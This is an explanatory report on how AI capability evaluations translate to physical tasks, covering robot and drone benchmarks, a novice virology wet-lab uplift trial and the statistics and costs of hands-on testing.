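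Berman and colleagues warn that testing a model in isolation understates what it can do as part of a robot system, which would normally include a trained controller. This is a good reason to include a controller in safety tests, but language models do not always work well with one. On 40 tasks that a controller had already learned, every language model that supervised it did worse than the controller alone. On three new tasks that the controller could never complete, the strongest models helped somewhat. A fair test of what a model can do therefore has to try several arrangements.

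### A robot dog and a drone

A model that can't control a machine well may still help people get it working. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested this with eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts. It randomly split them into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude, and gave them a day to program four-legged robots to fetch a beach ball.

The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed incorrect advice online, dismissed the easiest way to connect, and needed a hint from the organisers. But that team was faster at writing a program to steer the robot. With only two teams, differences between the people could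 explain much of the result.

Claude Opus 4.1, the model in that experiment, could not get past the connection stage alone. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working almost by itself. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks both teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it.

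The model still couldn't fetch the ball. Its programs moved the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the start, but with too little control. In the first experiment, people had nudged the ball home with a handheld controller, but neither team could write a program to do it in the time available, much as Polanyi would have expected. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked, so the skill could be put into code.

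For Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, Andon Labs built Drone-Bench, a benchmark in which a model has to write software that lets a small drone find and follow a particular person in an office. The benchmark divides this into five tasks: building a map from video, locating the drone on the map, flying between rooms, recognising the person and following them. To pass a task, the model's software has to match software that Andon's engineers wrote with the help of coding agents.

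Andon tested 15 models in simulation. Claude Fable 5 did best, passing four of the five tasks in its best runs but three on average. The best run came from ten attempts, so it can include a pass on a task the model usually fails. A model that passes a task 20% of the time has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). According to Anthropic, models' average performance trails their best by about six months.

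On a real drone, Fable 5's software followed a person more closely than the engineers' version did. But it could not fly the drone between rooms, and once flew it into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. These failures came from mapping, the one task Fable 5 never passed, because errors in the map also caused errors in locating the drone and choosing its route. Fable 5 passed the other four tasks, but the share of tasks passed did not measure how much of the job the drone could do. The separate scores are still useful because they show that a better map could suddenly make the whole job possible.

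### When the hands are human

Safety evaluators also use written questions to judge whether a model could help a novice do laboratory work that normally takes training. If it could, more people might be able to misuse biology. The limits of robot hardware don't apply here because a person sees, feels and handles the materials. Evaluators still have to show that the model's answers predict results in the laboratory, and that the people in the test resemble those who might misuse biology.

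The Virology Capabilities Test is a widely used set of 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in 2025 beat 94% of expert virologists on it, even within the experts' own specialities. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a similar result for the institute's own troubleshooting questions. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions, and the best models scored a little over 80%.

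Novices also do much better on written and computer-based tasks when they can use a model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments up to 13 hours to work on problems from eight sets of such tasks. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). AISI found that language models multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a workable experimental plan by 4.7, which would raise a 10% success rate, for example, to about 34%.

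Neither result shows what happens in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial that does. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, on five tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. They received goals and safety training but no instructions for the work, and assessors did not know who had used a model.

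The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with any effect from a cut of about three-quarters in the success rate to more than a doubling.

The interval is wide because few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

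Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. On the most successful core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, people with models were also more likely to reach the stage. Combining all five tasks in one analysis, the researchers estimated that models raise success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, but it is still evidence against a very large effect for people and models like these.

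The trial used the leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available partway through. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests, so those filters don't explain the small effect. General models have improved greatly since then, so the trial cannot show how much current ones would help.

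### Why the written tests and the trial disagreed

The written study used much the same generation of models as the laboratory trial, so newer models don't explain its much larger effect. The interval for the written study's effect, 2.63 to 6.87, starts just above the top of the trial's, 0.74 to 2.62. But the two effects measure different kinds of success, answering a question correctly and completing a task over several weeks.

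The novices' lack of manual skill, which words could not give them, only partly explains the trial's results. Growing cells was expected to be hard because people usually learn the manual skill from a mentor, yet more than half of the group without models managed it. The models' wrong answers were also part of the problem. The models helped least with a task that required working out which materials to use, and their answers on that task were often wrong.

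A written test may not reveal such errors. In the Virology Capabilities Test, the model has to pick the correct statements from a list. A novice in a laboratory has no such list, has to decide what to ask, and may not recognise a wrong answer.

People also didn't use the models as well as they could have. In the written study, models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so some of the models' knowledge was lost even when the task was only written. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a picture could have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But Hong and colleagues found that heavier users did no better at growing cells, so using the models more might not have helped.

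Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. A video can show careful handling, which is difficult to describe. One demonstration similarly helped GPT-6 Astra fold clothes.

Some evidence points towards a larger effect. AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It doesn't give success rates or say how novices without a model did, so the studies are hard to compare with the trial. The link between use and success may also arise because determined people ask more questions and succeed more often anyway. AISI also checked some model-written plans in a real laboratory and found them feasible. This shows that models can write good enough instructions, but not that a novice could carry them out.

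Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that access to models would more than double the share of participants who completed the trial's core tasks, from 12% to 27%. They overestimated both rates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts.

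### How to read a question-based score

When someone uses a question score as evidence of physical ability, a few checks can prevent the most common mistakes.

- Find out which questions the model answered. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its model, gives a score on the Virology Capabilities Test that leaves out 172 of the 279 questions because they need images. The remaining 107 can't show whether the model can tell from a photograph what has gone wrong. The report warns readers not to treat the score as a result for the full test.
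- Look for physical tests of the same models. If a higher question score went with better physical performance in several of them, including models from the same company, the score is useful for comparing similar models. Without such tests, it measures only knowledge.
- Check who will use the answers. An expert can spot a wrong suggestion and ask a better question, so a model that is useful to experts may be much less useful to novices.
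- Ask how hard the evaluators tried to get a good result. A failure with one interface, or after the model refused to answer, is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.
- Ask whether the score is an average or the best of several attempts. The best attempt matters if one success could do serious harm. For a robot that has to work every day, the average is the better guide.
- Don't assume that success carries over to new objects, places or tasks. Epoch AI found that few robot demonstrations test this, and advises against assuming it unless a test has shown it.

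A score below expert level used to be more useful for judging safety than a high score is now. If a model could not answer basic questions about a procedure, it was unlikely to guide a novice through it. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, companies relied on such scores to help rule out danger until models began to beat experts on most biology tests. A high score can't help rule out danger, but it also doesn't show that a novice using the model would succeed.

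### What a hands-on test costs

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to develop and that LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. Running an existing written test on a new model costs very little, whereas a trial needs new participants. But models often beat these tests within months, so developers have to keep writing new ones.

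Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models during that time. A company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. METR therefore suggests running trials about every six months to check whether the cheaper written tests still predict what people can do. This schedule would work only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result. If it has already published the model's weights, people can keep using their own copies.

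A trial also needs enough people to detect the effect. Researchers would need about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with a standard statistical test. At the same cost per person, that would come to almost $8 million, though METR says most of the costs are fixed, so the total would probably be lower. Recording how far each person gets, as Active Site did, is a cheaper way to learn more from the same number of people.

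Robot tests are usually smaller. The 30 Butter-Bench runs for one model would take 7.5 hours at 15 minutes each. Thirty runs are enough to tell a score of 40% from one of 95%, but showing that a robot is reliable takes many more. To be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 successes in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At ten minutes per attempt, that would take 50 hours for a single task, and any failure would increase the number of attempts needed.
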